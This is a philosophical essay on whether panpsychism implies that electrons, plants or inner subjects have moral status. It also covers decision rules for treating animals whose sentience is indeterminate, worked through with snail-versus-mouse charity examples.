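Vinding gives good reasons to doubt that electrons suffer, but someone may still think they do, or agree with most panpsychists that they have experiences of some kind. It is hard to see how such a person could use consciousness to decide which things to protect. The objection takes three forms:

- No contrast: Burning an old friend is far worse than burning an old newspaper, partly because the friend is conscious. If the newspaper is conscious too, this no longer explains the difference.
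- Numbers: There are so many simple things that, if each matters even slightly, together they outweigh every person and animal.
- Ignorance: We have no idea what would help or harm an electron, so a duty to consider its interests would not tell us to do anything.

Gottlieb and Fischer, who use the example of the newspaper and the friend, conclude that panpsychism probably means that more beings matter morally but has few practical consequences, if any. In effect, they answer the objection about the number of electrons by appealing to our ignorance about them.

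### Newspapers and friends

Burning a newspaper or a person rearranges the electrons in them without destroying those electrons, but it also kills the person. Panpsychists who believe that particles and people are conscious, but not newspapers, can therefore agree with everyone else that only burning the person ends a conscious life.

Universalists believe that the newspaper as a whole is conscious, so they need another answer. They can say that it has no thoughts, wants or fears because nothing in its structure or behaviour corresponds to them, as Roelofs and Buchanan said of rocks. A property that everything has can still guide our choices if things have it in different forms or amounts. Everything in a house has mass, for example, but removal workers still use mass to decide which items need two people to lift. But universalists then have to say which forms of consciousness matter morally,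 and other panpsychists face the same question about particles.

### Do electrons matter at all?

Gottlieb and Fischer consider the usual form of Russellian panpsychism, which holds that the smallest particles are conscious. They use electrons as their example and ask whether these matter morally, how much, and whether this gives us reasons to act differently.

They assume that a being matters if its life can go better or worse for it. On one view, this is true of every conscious being. To test the view, they imagine Grey, whose only possible experience is of a still, uniform grey field. The experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so it seems nothing could be good or bad for Grey. But some philosophers believe that knowledge is good for us whether or not we enjoy it, and some think that having an experience is a way of knowing something. If both claims are right, Grey has a little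 of something good, and so does any electron that has experiences. Even then, Grey's life would never get better or worse from one moment to the next, so the most anyone could do for him would be to prolong it.

Grey has moral status under broad sentientism but not under narrow sentientism. Roelofs and Kuske describe an intermediate view, motivational sentientism, on which a being has moral status if some of its conscious states give or present reasons for it to act. On this view, the philosophical Vulcan, which has goals but never feels good or bad, has moral status, but Grey does not.

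Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, objects to motivational sentientism with a case in which a tram is heading for an insect. We could divert the tram onto a track where it would kill five beings who resemble people and have rich streams of consciousness, but have no preferences. If the insect has some motivation, motivational sentientists should divert the tram, which Coleman finds monstrous. The case gives us some reason to think that motivation is not all that matters, but little reason to think that electrons matter, because the five beings, unlike electrons, have complex minds.

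### Does repulsion hurt?

For narrow sentientists, electrons matter only if their experiences have valence. Gottlieb and Fischer think it plausible that these experiences have valence if panpsychism is true. Suppose Jane falls down the stairs and breaks a bone. Panpsychists want to explain her pain entirely by what her particles experience and how they are arranged. Gottlieb and Fischer do not see how this could work unless the particles' experiences had some valence. They also cite Itay Shani, who argues that the most basic experiences are feelings rather than sensations such as colours.

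Roelofs and Kuske call this the genetic argument. They reply that valence might come from combining experiences that only somewhat resemble it. Sigmund Freud, for example, wrote of raw excitations that the mind has to "bind" before the drive towards pleasure can govern them.

This reply could create a problem for panpsychists. Many of them reject physicalism because they cannot see how experience could come from things that have none. If good and bad feelings can come from neutral ones, a physicalist may ask why experience could not come from nonconscious matter. Panpsychists can answer that neutral and painful experiences are at least both experiences, so the change is smaller. This answer is reasonable, but they still need to explain how the change happens.

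Another way to find out whether electrons feel pain is to look at how they behave. Many panpsychists can use this method, even though they think an electron can be conscious without acting as if it were. They believe that the structure of a being's experience matches the way it functions, and we know from our own case how pain and pleasure affect behaviour.

Tomasik suggested that the repulsion between two electrons is a crude form of noticing and avoiding something harmful. Roelofs and Kuske answer that the electrons might equally be moving apart because distance is pleasant, or because they enjoy being pushed. When the forces on a particle balance, it might be blissfully content or painfully frustrated, and its behaviour doesn't favour either description.

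If the genetic argument is sound, electrons feel good or bad, and this symmetry means we cannot tell which. Otherwise, the symmetry is evidence that they feel neither, because their behaviour is too simple to fit the pattern of pain or pleasure. The second conclusion seems better supported, since the genetic argument depends on the unproved claim that valence cannot come from anything else.

The same reasoning can help us decide where valence begins. A plant that turns towards the light might be relieving discomfort or pursuing pleasure. We have more evidence when an animal weighs several drives, such as hunger and fear, which brains seem well suited to do. Roelofs and Kuske add that what is biologically good or bad for an organism often differs from what feels good or bad to it. Damaged tissue does not hurt if an anaesthetic blocks the resulting brain activity, and people can be delighted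 to avoid having children, although nothing could be worse for them in evolutionary terms. Some panpsychists nevertheless think that things can matter to any living organism. Freya Mathews argues that an organism, unlike a heat-seeking missile, has ends of its own because it maintains itself.

The table shows which things would have moral status on different combinations of these views.

| What gives a being moral status | If every collection of things is conscious | If only particles and living things are conscious |
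|---|---|---|
| Any consciousness | Everything | Particles and living things |
| Valence, which all conscious things have | Everything | Particles and living things |
| Valence, which only living things have | Living things | Living things |
| Valence, which only animals with brains have | Animals with brains | Animals with brains |

Roelofs and Kuske call the results in the top two rows radical, but they expect panpsychism to have mostly moderate implications. Someone who thinks only special systems are conscious needs strong evidence before attributing consciousness to a wasp. A panpsychist needs only evidence that the wasp is unified and has feelings as a whole. They therefore suggest that the average panpsychist is confident about insects and unsure about plants, while other people are confident about mammals and birds and unsure about insects.

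### How much would one electron matter?

If electrons do matter, we might hope that each matters very little. Gottlieb and Fischer describe two ways to defend this view. Suppose we can spare either 5 people or 2,500 pigs ten minutes of pain, which would reduce each individual's welfare by 5 units. If a person has a moral status of 1 and a pig has a moral status of 0.001, then helping the people is worth 5 × 1 × 5 = 25 and helping the pigs is worth 5 × 0.001 × 2,500 = 12.5. Someone who rejects differences in moral status can reach the same result by claiming that each pig would lose only 0.005 units of welfare.

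Anyone who gives sentient electrons a lower moral status than people has to say what moral status depends on. Gottlieb and Fischer consider replaceability. If a rosemary bush dies, a new one can take its place, but a new child does not make up for the death of another. If children are irreplaceable because each has a conscious point of view, sentient electrons are irreplaceable too. If children are irreplaceable because they are conscious of themselves, newborn babies may be replaceable, which is hard to accept. Many philosophers also think that all consciousness includes some consciousness of oneself, in which case electrons might be conscious of themselves too.

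The alternative is that an electron has a small capacity for welfare. This capacity depends on how good or bad its life can be at any moment and on how long it lives. Electrons last as long as the universe, and the philosopher Patrick Lewtas argues that they would have experiences continuously. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that if electrons can have any welfare, each can have far more than a human being.

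The long existence of electrons doesn't imply that they have a greater capacity for welfare than people. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, roughly 170 million times as long as a human life of 80 years. An electron as old as the universe would have had a greater capacity for welfare than a person only if its experiences could be more than about one 170-millionth as good or bad as ours. A longer future would lower this threshold, but electrons might still fall below it. And when we decide whether to spare someone ten minutes of pain, it matters how bad those minutes would be, not how long the sufferer has existed.

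### What could we do for an electron?

Gottlieb and Fischer think panpsychism would not change our behaviour. Their main reason is that, although everything we do moves electrons about, we don't know whether moving them is good or bad for them. This reason does not depend on how much electrons matter.

The clearest way to affect an electron is to destroy it. In particle accelerators and hospital PET scanners, electrons meet positrons, their antimatter counterparts, and the two annihilate to produce photons. On a common view, death is bad for someone if it deprives them of a good future, and good if it spares them a bad one. We don't know whether an electron's future would have been good, so we can't tell whether annihilation harms it. There is further uncertainty because some philosophers think death is never bad for the one who dies, and because physicists may discover that electrons are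 not fundamental.

A theory of welfare wouldn't be enough to tell us how to treat electrons. Even if we knew that pain is bad for them, we wouldn't know what causes it. If eels moved away from one another and towards something else, their evolution and physiology would give us reason to think that they dislike being near each other and like the other thing. We have no such reason with electrons. Gottlieb and Fischer compare electrons to sentient aliens who are too far away for us to affect, and who therefore deserve our concern but make no difference to our decisions. We know more about what damages plants, so if plants are conscious, we may have reasons to treat them differently.

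Someone might object that, given how many electrons there are, we ought to devote a great deal of resources to finding out what is good for them. Gottlieb and Fischer reply that nobody knows how to begin. They add that when the chance of success is extremely low, we are obliged to try only if we should always maximise expected value, which many philosophers deny.

Tomasik makes a different objection to the claim that the possible goods and harms cancel out because we are ignorant about them. He thinks suffering matters more than happiness. If an electron's life is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, its expected value is zero. If we count suffering double, the expected value becomes ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½, so it would be better if fewer electrons existed. He also suspects that some people stop thinking about the question too early because they don't want to spend their lives helping atoms.

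Gottlieb and Fischer's conclusion therefore depends on treating good and bad alike. But even on Tomasik's view, it holds for almost everything we do, because actions like cooking a meal or building a house neither create nor destroy electrons, and we still can't tell which arrangement of electrons would be better.

Our ignorance also reduces how much panpsychists have to give up. Gottlieb and Fischer mention David Lewis, who believed that every possible world is as real as ours, including worlds with talking donkeys. His view is much easier to accept if it doesn't permit us to let children drown. They think panpsychists can likewise reasonably accept that electrons matter, because this doesn't require anyone to neglect people.

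### When electrons outnumber people

Tomasik's view does raise the possibility of neglecting people. Open Philanthropy records his suggestion that a single electron would never make a practical difference, but that the roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons in the universe might. Suppose that each of the world's 8 × 10⁹ people has a moral weight of 1 and each electron has a weight of w. The electrons outweigh the people if:

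10⁸⁰ × w > 8 × 10⁹, which means w > 8 × 10⁻⁷¹

This is an extremely low threshold. Tomasik's illustrative figure for how well an electron fits the concept "conscious" was 0.01 per cent. If we used that as each electron's moral weight, the electrons' total weight would be 10⁷⁶, more than 10⁶⁶ times that of all people. Including animals would hardly change this. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and even if each had the same weight as a person, the electrons would outweigh them all if each electron's weight were more than 10⁻⁶¹.

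However, our decisions affect only a tiny share of the universe. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁶ electrons. If each had a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁷¹, together they would count for about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a person, so we could ignore them when boiling a kettle. For the water to matter as much as one person, each electron would need a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The calculation for the whole universe therefore matters mainly to people who hope to influence the very distant future, or who want to know whether the universe is good or bad on balance.

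The calculation also assumes that we know what to count. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (Tomasik, 2015) describes Block's thought experiment in which the people of China use radios to do the work of a brain's neurons. If the whole nation then has a mind, it seems right to count that mind as well as each citizen. But if one citizen puts down her radio, everyone else still forms a working system. We could count the whole nation and the nation without her as two minds, although they are almost identical.

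Tomasik finds no good way to count overlapping minds. Counting only the smallest leaves out a nation's experiences, and counting only the largest leaves out its citizens'. If we count every collection of atoms, the total depends mostly on trivial variations, such as your body together with a little of the air in front of your forehead. He considers looking for the smallest systems that match a template for each kind of experience, but there might be as many templates as systems. For now he continues to count whatever seem to be the most distinct individuals at each level, which he admits is a makeshift.

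### Four ways to limit the electrons' weight

Muehlhauser's cut-off would reduce the electrons' total weight to zero, however many there are. But we might have put the cut-off in the wrong place. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that electrons have a weight of 10⁻⁴ and are otherwise almost certain that they have none. Each electron's expected weight is then 10⁻¹⁶, so the expected weight of all the electrons in the universe is still more than 10⁵⁴ times that of all the people.

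Tomasik has a reply to this, because he regards the weight of electrons as a moral question, not a factual one. Theories that disagree about morality may have no common unit. If we measure everything in human lives, the theory that gives electrons some weight dominates. But if we measure everything in electrons, a person is worth 10,000 electrons on that theory and infinitely many on the theory that gives electrons no weight, so people dominate. We have no basis for choosing between these units. This blocks the argument from a small chance, but it also prevents us from averaging the two theories in the usual way.

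A steep decline in moral weight would avoid the need for a cut-off. If a system's weight halves with every step away from a human being, electrons have to be at least 233 steps away for people to outweigh them, since 2⁻²³³ is about 7 × 10⁻⁷¹. But if, like Tomasik, we think insects matter a great deal, the same rule must not reduce their weight to almost nothing. We also risk choosing the rate of decline just to get the answer we want. Physical processes will probably continue long after the last animals have died, so if we count the future, the decline has to be far steeper.

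We could instead refuse to add up small harms. If no number of slight harms is as bad as one terrible harm, the number of electrons doesn't matter. But numbers do seem to matter in ordinary cases, since it is worse for five people to break a leg than for one. We can also imagine a series of pains, each slightly milder than the one before, that starts with agony and ends with whatever an electron might feel. If enough of the slightly milder pains are always worse than one of the stronger, then enough of the mildest are worse than the agony. People who reject this conclusion have to say that at some point in the series, no number of slightly milder pains is worse than a single stronger one, and any point they choose will seem arbitrary.

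The last option is to compromise between theories. Tomasik uses something like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary method", in which each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how much we believe it, and the delegates bargain. According to Open Philanthropy, he dislikes the idea that suffering in physics could dominate his moral decisions, and would to some extent prefer to limit his concern to beings such as complex vertebrates. He once suggested devoting 10 per cent of his resources to the obvious suffering of higher animals, 25 per cent to insects and similar creatures, 40 per cent to digital minds in the far future, and 25 per cent to the most speculative possibilities, including physics.

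The moral parliament keeps concern for electrons from dominating our decisions, but only because it limits that concern's influence no matter how much is at stake. The outcome also depends on how we divide our views into parties. If we counted concern for atoms and concern for empty space as separate parties, they might get more seats between them than a single party for physics would. The method is a sensible way to act while we are unsure whether electrons matter, but it doesn't settle the question, and someone confident that electrons have no moral weight has no reason to give concern for them any seats.

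### Minds inside our bodies

Panpsychists who worry about beings outside us may be overlooking some inside us. Coleman presents a letter from "Vincent", who claims to be Coleman's visual cortex. Vincent reads whatever Coleman reads, cannot choose when to start or stop, and will never have a body or a friend. He doesn't claim to be in much pain, but he believes a being with such a sophisticated mind should not exist only to serve another. The human visual cortex has four to six billion neurons, compared with about 300 million in the whole cerebral cortex of a cat. If complexity makes a cat conscious, it is hard to see why it wouldn't make Vincent conscious too.

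Coleman considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. Some panpsychists might say that new subjects appear only at the level of particles and whole animals, but a rule that skipped everything in between would seem designed to exclude Vincent. Coleman also regards integrated information theory's version of this rule, the exclusion postulate, as ad hoc. Others deny that two subjects can share an experience, but Vincent and Coleman need not share any, because Vincent could have his own visual experiences and pass on copies of their contents to Coleman.

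Coleman also argues that Vincent can matter morally even though he can't act, since we would not lose our moral status if God prevented us from acting. He thinks being able to act in principle is what counts, and Vincent's neurons might be able to run a body if someone connected them to one.

The weakest part of the case is its reliance on Vincent's complaints, which he can make only because Coleman gives him language, self-awareness and a wish for a different life. Coleman also concedes that Vincent may be wrong about what he is. A real visual cortex might have rich visual experiences without wanting anything. Roelofs and Kuske's symmetry argument applies to a visual cortex as well, since nothing in the way it processes an image suggests that it finds the work frustrating. Coleman insists that a contented slave is still badly off, but we say this about people because they could live in freedom,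 and a visual cortex has no other life available to it.

The cerebral hemispheres are a more plausible example. Roelofs points out in an online comment that no theoretical argument is needed to show that a hemisphere can be conscious by itself, because a person who has lost one hemisphere can remain conscious. Coleman quotes Evan Williams, who worries that in the worst case there are "300 million human slaves in America", one in the right hemisphere of each inhabitant. *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* (Crummett 2022) introduces the term "non-agential subjects" for beings inside an organism that have morally significant experiences but are not responsible for some or all of its voluntary actions. Crummett thinks typical adults may well contain such subjects, and that this would affect many questions in ethics.

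One of those questions is how to compare people with animals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. If the number of inner subjects is proportional to the number of neurons, and every inner subject suffers when the whole animal does, a person in pain contains about 390 times as many sufferers as a chicken in pain. But if small groups of neurons inside a brain are conscious, there is good reason to think tiny animals are too, so this way of counting may favour insects more than it favours people. Roelofs adds that if inner subjects can overlap, there may be no definite number of them.

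Universalists also face a problem about overlapping subjects. On their view, your brain minus any one of its atoms is also conscious, and presumably shares your headaches. If every subject's headache counted separately, each headache would be an unimaginable catastrophe. According to Coleman, Roelofs avoids this by arguing that when two overlapping subjects share one pain, we do not have twice as much reason to stop it. Coleman objects that if conjoined twins share a tumour, each of them has a tumour and each needs a doctor's attention. But this analogy is less convincing for two subjects that differ by a single atom, because they have the same thoughts and plans, whereas twins have separate lives that the tumour could ruin.

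Even if inner subjects exist, it is unclear what we should do about them. Freeing Vincent would kill the person who contains him, and Vincent would die too. Where inner subjects feel our pains, treating our pains is already the best way to help them. Coleman answers that a situation can be morally troubling even if nobody can change it, just as it would be troubling if we killed millions of conscious creatures with every breath. He uses this to argue that a benevolent God would be less likely to have created a world where panpsychism is true.

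### What panpsychists should eat

In The Panpsycast's *An Extract from Episode 25, Philip Goff and David Papineau Debate*, Goff says that he would probably be a vegetarian if he were not a panpsychist. If animals were the only conscious things, he could refuse to eat anything conscious. But he is very confident that plants are conscious as well, and he has to eat something, so he doesn't know where to draw the line. When the interviewer suggests giving priority to beings that can feel pain, Goff answers that trees might feel pain too.

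Papineau replies that we should ask which beings suffer rather than which are conscious. Laws on animal research strictly protect mammals and octopuses but let scientists do what they like to insects and most molluscs. Papineau thinks people spend too much effort on whether bees count as conscious, when they could study how flexibly bees behave and what attracts and repels them. He would accept killing animals for food if they lived without suffering and died painlessly.

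Papineau's advice is sound even for a panpsychist. If plants are conscious, it doesn't follow that they suffer as much as pigs, and there is much better evidence that pigs suffer. Goff himself says he takes animal suffering into account. Farm animals also usually eat far more plants than people would need if they ate plants directly, so someone worried about killing plants has another reason not to eat meat.

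### Would panpsychism make us less selfish?

Some panpsychists hope that their view will bring us closer to the rest of the world. Roelofs and Kuske discuss Hedda Hassel Mørch, who distinguishes four things people might mean by "we are all one". We might be parts of the same whole, have the same nature, share a deeper self behind our separate ones, or literally be the same person.

Selfishness would clearly be irrational only if we were all one person, since other people's pain would then be mine. I could be part of the same whole as someone, or made of the same stuff, and still rationally pursue my interests at their expense. Mørch finds the idea of a deeper shared self hard to understand, and thinks that panpsychism gives only moderate support to the claim that we are all one person. Anyone who makes that claim also has to explain how I can brush my teeth while you are asleep. So most panpsychists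 have about the same reasons as anyone else to care about other people.

### Does panpsychism refute sentientism?

Some philosophers think that if consciousness is everywhere, it can't be what gives a being moral status. Steinebrunner, in *The Ethical Implications of Radical Metaphysics of Consciousness*, puts the argument roughly as follows:

1. If panpsychism and sentientism are both true, then everything has moral status.
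2. Panpsychists cannot accept that everything has moral status.
3. They also cannot easily explain why electrons, despite being conscious, lack the capacities that moral status requires.
4. Therefore, if panpsychism is true, sentientism is false.

Steinebrunner leaves open whether we should respond by rejecting sentientism or panpsychism. But all three premises are doubtful. Premise 1 holds only if universalism is combined with either broad sentientism or the view that everything has valence. On other versions of panpsychism, a newspaper might have no moral status even if its particles do. Gottlieb and Fischer reject premise 2 because they think panpsychists can accept that electrons have moral status. Narrow sentientists who accept the symmetry argument can counter premise 3 by explaining why electrons have no moral status.

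Frankish, whom Roelofs and Kuske quote, argues that "a property so ubiquitous cannot in itself have any ethical significance". This doesn't follow, because how common something is does not determine whether it matters. If every creature in the universe were in agony, the agony would be no less bad. If consciousness is everywhere, we can't use it alone to decide which things to save from a fire, but it could still be part of the reason for saving them. Roelofs and Kuske also doubt that many panpsychists will agree with Frankish, since panpsychists usually argue for their view from the idea that consciousness is a deep and important feature of the world.

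Some of the radical conclusions that people attribute to panpsychism don't depend on it. Sebo (2022) argues in *Moral Circle Explosion* that we owe some consideration to quintillions of beings, including insects and certain AI systems, because we can't rule out that they matter and we now have the power to affect them. Unlike electrons, many of these beings behave in ways that help us judge what is good or bad for them, so concern for them could change what we do.

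One can also give up sentientism without being a panpsychist. In *Consciousness ain't all that*, Levy (2024) argues that we should take seriously the view that moral status rests on functional properties. Consciousness might be enough to give a being some value, but it might not be necessary and might add relatively little. This would explain why a friend matters so much more than a newspaper even if both are conscious, and why a conscious electron would have very little value however long it lasted. But a zombie has all the functional properties of a person, so on this view it would matter almost as much as one. Type-A physicalists, who think zombies are inconceivable, can comfortably accept this. Panpsychists usually think zombies are conceivable, so they would have to say that a being with no inner life could have nearly as strong a claim on us as a friend.

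## How to act when a system's sentience is indeterminate

Even if we set electrons aside, we still have to decide how to treat snails, crabs and perhaps computer programs. Most advice about such cases assumes that there is a fact we don't know, such as whether a crab can suffer, and that we should therefore consider how likely it is and how burdensome precautions would be. But if it is indeterminate whether a snail can suffer, there is no fact to know, and it is unclear what the likelihood would measure.

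### How precaution works

Birch opens his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience* with the case of Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors intubated her without sedation for months because they wrongly assumed that she was not conscious. He thinks we should err on the side of caution to avoid such mistakes. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) explain in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that, under Birch's rules, it is negligent to put a "sentience candidate" at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. A system is a candidate if there is evidence of a realistic possibility that it is sentient, and the evidence is rich enough to show what might harm it and what would help.

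Birch's sentience candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects. He classes snails and other gastropods as "investigation priorities", which don't qualify as candidates but which scientists should study further. He relies most on evidence that an animal represents risks and opportunities and weighs them against each other. Hermit crabs seem to do this when they trade off the strength of an electric shock against the quality of their shell.

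Birch decides which possibilities are realistic by asking whether a view lies within a "zone of reasonable disagreement" among scientists. He excludes biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient, as merely speculative, so plants are not even investigation priorities. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain, which support Birch's case for fish and insects, are not speculative too. They suggest that he could instead treat a species as a candidate if more than 20 per cent of academics in the relevant fields thought it more than 20 per cent likely to be sentient. Electrons would fail Birch's test no matter how seriously we took panpsychism, because nobody knows what would harm one.

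Sebo and Robert Long argue that about a one-in-a-thousand chance of sentience is enough for moral consideration when the possible harm is severe, according to Mikeda's *When Should We Protect AI* (2026).

Precaution in the strict sense means giving the worst outcome more weight than it has in an expected value calculation. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of accepting a certain loss of 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500. The expected loss from the risk is only 5 units, so the trade makes sense only with that extra weight. Adding it may be reasonable when one of the possibilities is true and we don't know which, as with Bainbridge. But if a snail is a borderline case, there is no hidden truth about whether it suffers or feels nothing for us to guard against.

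### What would the probability measure?

*Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) describes a case in which you may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. If you have forgotten what you said, you can ask the other guests. But suppose you remember every word and exactly how drunk you were, and the result was a borderline case of promising. Then the guests can't tell you anything that would settle whether you promised. Williams observes that wondering, hoping and gathering evidence all seem out of place once you know that there is no fact to find.

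Epistemicists can keep ordinary probabilities, because they believe that "sentient" has a sharp boundary we cannot locate. Williams doubts that epistemicism works for "permissible". Williamson says we can't locate a word's boundary because small changes in how people speak would move it. But if another community applied "permissible" to different acts, and still used it to guide action and assign blame, we would think they disagreed with us about what is permissible, not that they were talking about something else. The word's boundary therefore doesn't seem to move with usage. This is a problem for epistemicism about what we ought to do, though an epistemicist could still say that "sentient" has a hidden boundary.

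Anyone who is unsure whether a system is borderline needs to separate the probability that it is determinately sentient from the probability that it is borderline, which a single figure might combine. Suppose we think there is a 5 per cent chance that snails are determinately sentient, a 60 per cent chance that they are borderline, and a 35 per cent chance that they are determinately not sentient. The 5 per cent is an ordinary probability, and it is fifty times Sebo and Long's threshold of 0.1 per cent. Their threshold therefore still applies for anyone who is not sure that snails are borderline, and the evidence doesn't yet justify being sure.

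The threshold doesn't determine how to count the 60 per cent probability that a snail is borderline sentient. The snail's expected weight, as a share of what it would be if the snail were determinately sentient, is 5 per cent if borderline sentience counts for nothing and 65 per cent if it counts in full. More research on snails could change the three probabilities, but it could not establish how much a borderline case matters, so we need a rule designed for indeterminacy.

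### Snails or mice

Suppose a charity can use a fixed sum to save either 1,000 snails or 100 mice from being poisoned. Mice are clearly sentient and snails are borderline. Saving a mouse is worth 4 units, and saving a snail is worth 1 unit if snails are sentient and nothing if they are not. Assume for simplicity that there are two equally acceptable ways to draw the line between sentient and nonsentient animals, one that counts snails as sentient and one that doesn't. The charity can also divide its money. Half the sum would save 700 snails and the other half 70 mice, because the charity would start with the animals that are easiest to reach.

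| How the charity spends the money | Value if snails count as sentient | Value if they do not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on snails | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| All on mice | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Half on each | 980 | 280 | 630 |

One rule is to weight each snail by how far it counts as sentient. If snails are sentient on half of the acceptable lines, each counts for half a unit. *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017) discusses a rule of this kind, which adds up an option's value on every acceptable line. The half-unit weighting favours dividing the money, as the last column shows, although this is only second best wherever we draw the line. The charity doesn't need to know the exact degree of sentience, because with these figures dividing the money comes out best for any degree between about 0.17 and 0.93.

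Compromise isn't always wise. If half the sum saved only 400 snails and the other half only 40 mice, the average value would be 360, lower than that of either pure option. Bales uses a similar case to argue that a good rule must depend on how much better or worse each option is, not just on how the options rank.

It would be a mistake to choose an option only by the degree to which it is right, because that ignores how much is at stake. Williams suggests that people who think truth comes in degrees could choose the option that is "permissible" to the highest degree, but admits that a similar rule is known to fail for ordinary uncertainty. If snails are sentient to degree 0.3, spending everything on mice is right to degree 0.7. Under this rule, the charity should therefore spend everything on mice, even though that would be worth only 400 on average and dividing the money would be worth 490.

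How much a borderline animal counts can also depend on one's theory of vagueness. Williams imagines a bower bird, which loves blue objects, and supposes that the value of an outcome for the bird is the number of objects for which "this is blue" is true. A greenish-blue fork adds nothing if borderline statements are neither true nor false, 1 if they are both true and false, and 0.6 if it is true to degree 0.6 that the fork is blue. If we counted sentient animals this way, the 1,000 snails could be worth nothing, 1,000 units or something in between. So to conclude that each borderline snail counts for half, we also have to defend a particular way of counting.

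### Right on some lines or on all of them

Williams defends a more permissive rule: an act is permitted unless it is determinately wrong. The charity may then spend everything on snails, which is best if the line is drawn to count them as sentient, or everything on mice, which is best if it is not. It may not divide the money, because that is never best. Williams argues that anyone who criticises the charity for choosing snails has to assume that snails are not sentient, which takes sides on a question that has no answer.

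Bales found a counterexample to the permissive rule. In an adapted version, another project would save the same 100 mice plus 200 snails for the same price. If snails are not sentient, both mouse projects are worth 400 and tie for best, so the rule allows the charity to choose either. But the new project is never worse, and it is worth 200 more if snails are sentient, so we can criticise choosing the old one without taking a position on whether they are. Bales therefore suggests excluding any option when another is at least as good on every line and better on at least one.

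Even with this correction, the permissive rule gives little guidance. It allows the charity to choose the mice whether it could otherwise save 401 snails or a million. Someone who thinks the number of snails should matter will prefer to assign each snail a weight.

A stricter rule requires the charity to do what is right on every acceptable way of drawing the line. None of the three options in the table qualifies, so the rule forbids all of them. Williams rejects such rules because we want advice that we can follow, and "do neither" is not such advice. The rule is useful only when some option is right on every acceptable line. If the same sum could save 1,000 mice, and half the sum could save 700, saving mice would be the best choice wherever we drew the line, and the charity would not have to settle how much a snail counts. Even if snails count as sentient, saving the mice would be worth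 4,000 units, against 3,500 for dividing the money and 1,000 for saving only snails.

Under this rule, clearly sentient animals don't always come first. In the original case, saving the 100 mice is determinately good but not determinately best. Birch considers a principle that would always give priority to clearly sentient animals, which would require the charity to save one mouse rather than a million snails. He also considers giving such animals a finite bonus. If the bonus multiplied the value of saving a mouse by 3, the mice would be worth 1,200 and would outweigh the snails. A bonus of 2.5 would produce a tie, as if each snail counted for 0.4. The bonus is therefore another way of weighting by degree, and Birch points out that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to choose its size.

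If we could save either a clearly sentient animal or a borderline one from torture, but not both, it would be odd to say that neither choice is better. This counts against treating borderline animals exactly like clearly sentient ones, although doing so would let us avoid choosing a number.

### Settling the line by choice

The last rule is to decide whether to count the system as sentient and then stay consistent. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) argues that a rational person resolves the indeterminacy arbitrarily, but that the choice limits what she may do afterwards. If the charity chooses snails this year because it counts them as sentient, it should keep doing so next year.

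We have reason to stick to a line because switching can leave us worse off whichever line we use to judge the result. Suppose the charity has paid to save 100 mice. It decides that snails are sentient and swaps the mice for 1,000 snails. Later it decides that snails are not sentient and swaps them for 90 mice. Each swap is an improvement by the line the charity was using at the time, but it ends up saving 90 mice instead of the original 100, with no snails saved in either case.

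*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* argues that no rules of rationality are essentially about consistency over time, and so objects to Williams's theory. On this view, the charity should consider only its present situation when deciding whether to make the second swap. It could still avoid the loss if it foresaw both offers, because a plan that ends with 90 mice is worse on every line than keeping 100. But if the second offer came as a surprise, only a commitment to the earlier choice would prevent the loss.

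Williams admits that such choices should make us "queasy", because we act on a judgement that could just as easily have gone the other way. That may be tolerable if only a few animals are borderline. But if "conscious" could refer either to our neural mechanism or to the function it performs, a single arbitrary choice would determine how we treat birds, fish, octopuses, insects and perhaps robots whenever their interests conflicted with those of mammals. Birch thinks "queasiness" is too weak a word for this.

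Birch imagines birds that introspect and think about ethics as we do. They could decide that only creatures with their own neural mechanism are conscious, and so give humans no more priority than nonconscious beings that behave the same way. If we are entitled to favour animals that share our neural mechanism, the birds seem equally entitled to favour those that share theirs. The same worry arises if each side merely gives the other less weight.

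If Williams is right that moral words keep their meaning across communities, we and the birds would disagree about whose suffering comes first, and at most one side could be right. So it seems a mistake to give an animal priority just because it shares our neurons. Both sides could instead agree to care about the function they share. But they would then be choosing it for moral reasons, and it would no longer matter whether "conscious" referred to it.

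### Is consciousness too ordinary to carry moral status?

Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, thinks we should not rely on consciousness at all to decide what matters. He rejects the view that conscious states have a special value that the most similar nonconscious states lack. One of his arguments runs roughly as follows:

1. The mind is material.
2. Conscious states seem in introspection to be non-physical and immediately known, but they are neither.
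3. Therefore, "conscious" refers, if to anything, to whatever material process causes our introspective judgements. For many animals and machines, it is indeterminate whether what they have is similar enough to count.
4. A property that gives beings a special moral status must be determinately present or absent in most cases.
5. Therefore, consciousness does not give beings a special moral status.

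His other argument doesn't depend on indeterminacy. We are confident that conscious pain matters in a special way because this seems obvious when we introspect. If introspection misleads us about what pain is, we have less reason to trust it about how much pain matters.

According to Kammerer, Leonard Dung accepts premise 4 but denies that premise 3 follows from the first two. If type-A physicalism is true, our concept of consciousness may include shared beliefs about what consciousness does, and those beliefs could single out one property. Dung adds that the concept includes the idea that consciousness is rarely indeterminate.

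Kammerer answers with a story about identical twins who both introduce themselves as Bob. Someone who meets them on different days believes Bob is one person, but this belief doesn't make "Bob" refer to just one of them. Our other beliefs about consciousness don't settle which property the word refers to, because they conflict. Many people deny that the population of China would form a conscious mind by imitating neurons, which suggests that biology matters. Many also believe they would stay conscious if silicon parts gradually replaced their neurons, which suggests that only function matters. Kammerer has the stronger argument, since nobody has shown that our shared beliefs favour one property.

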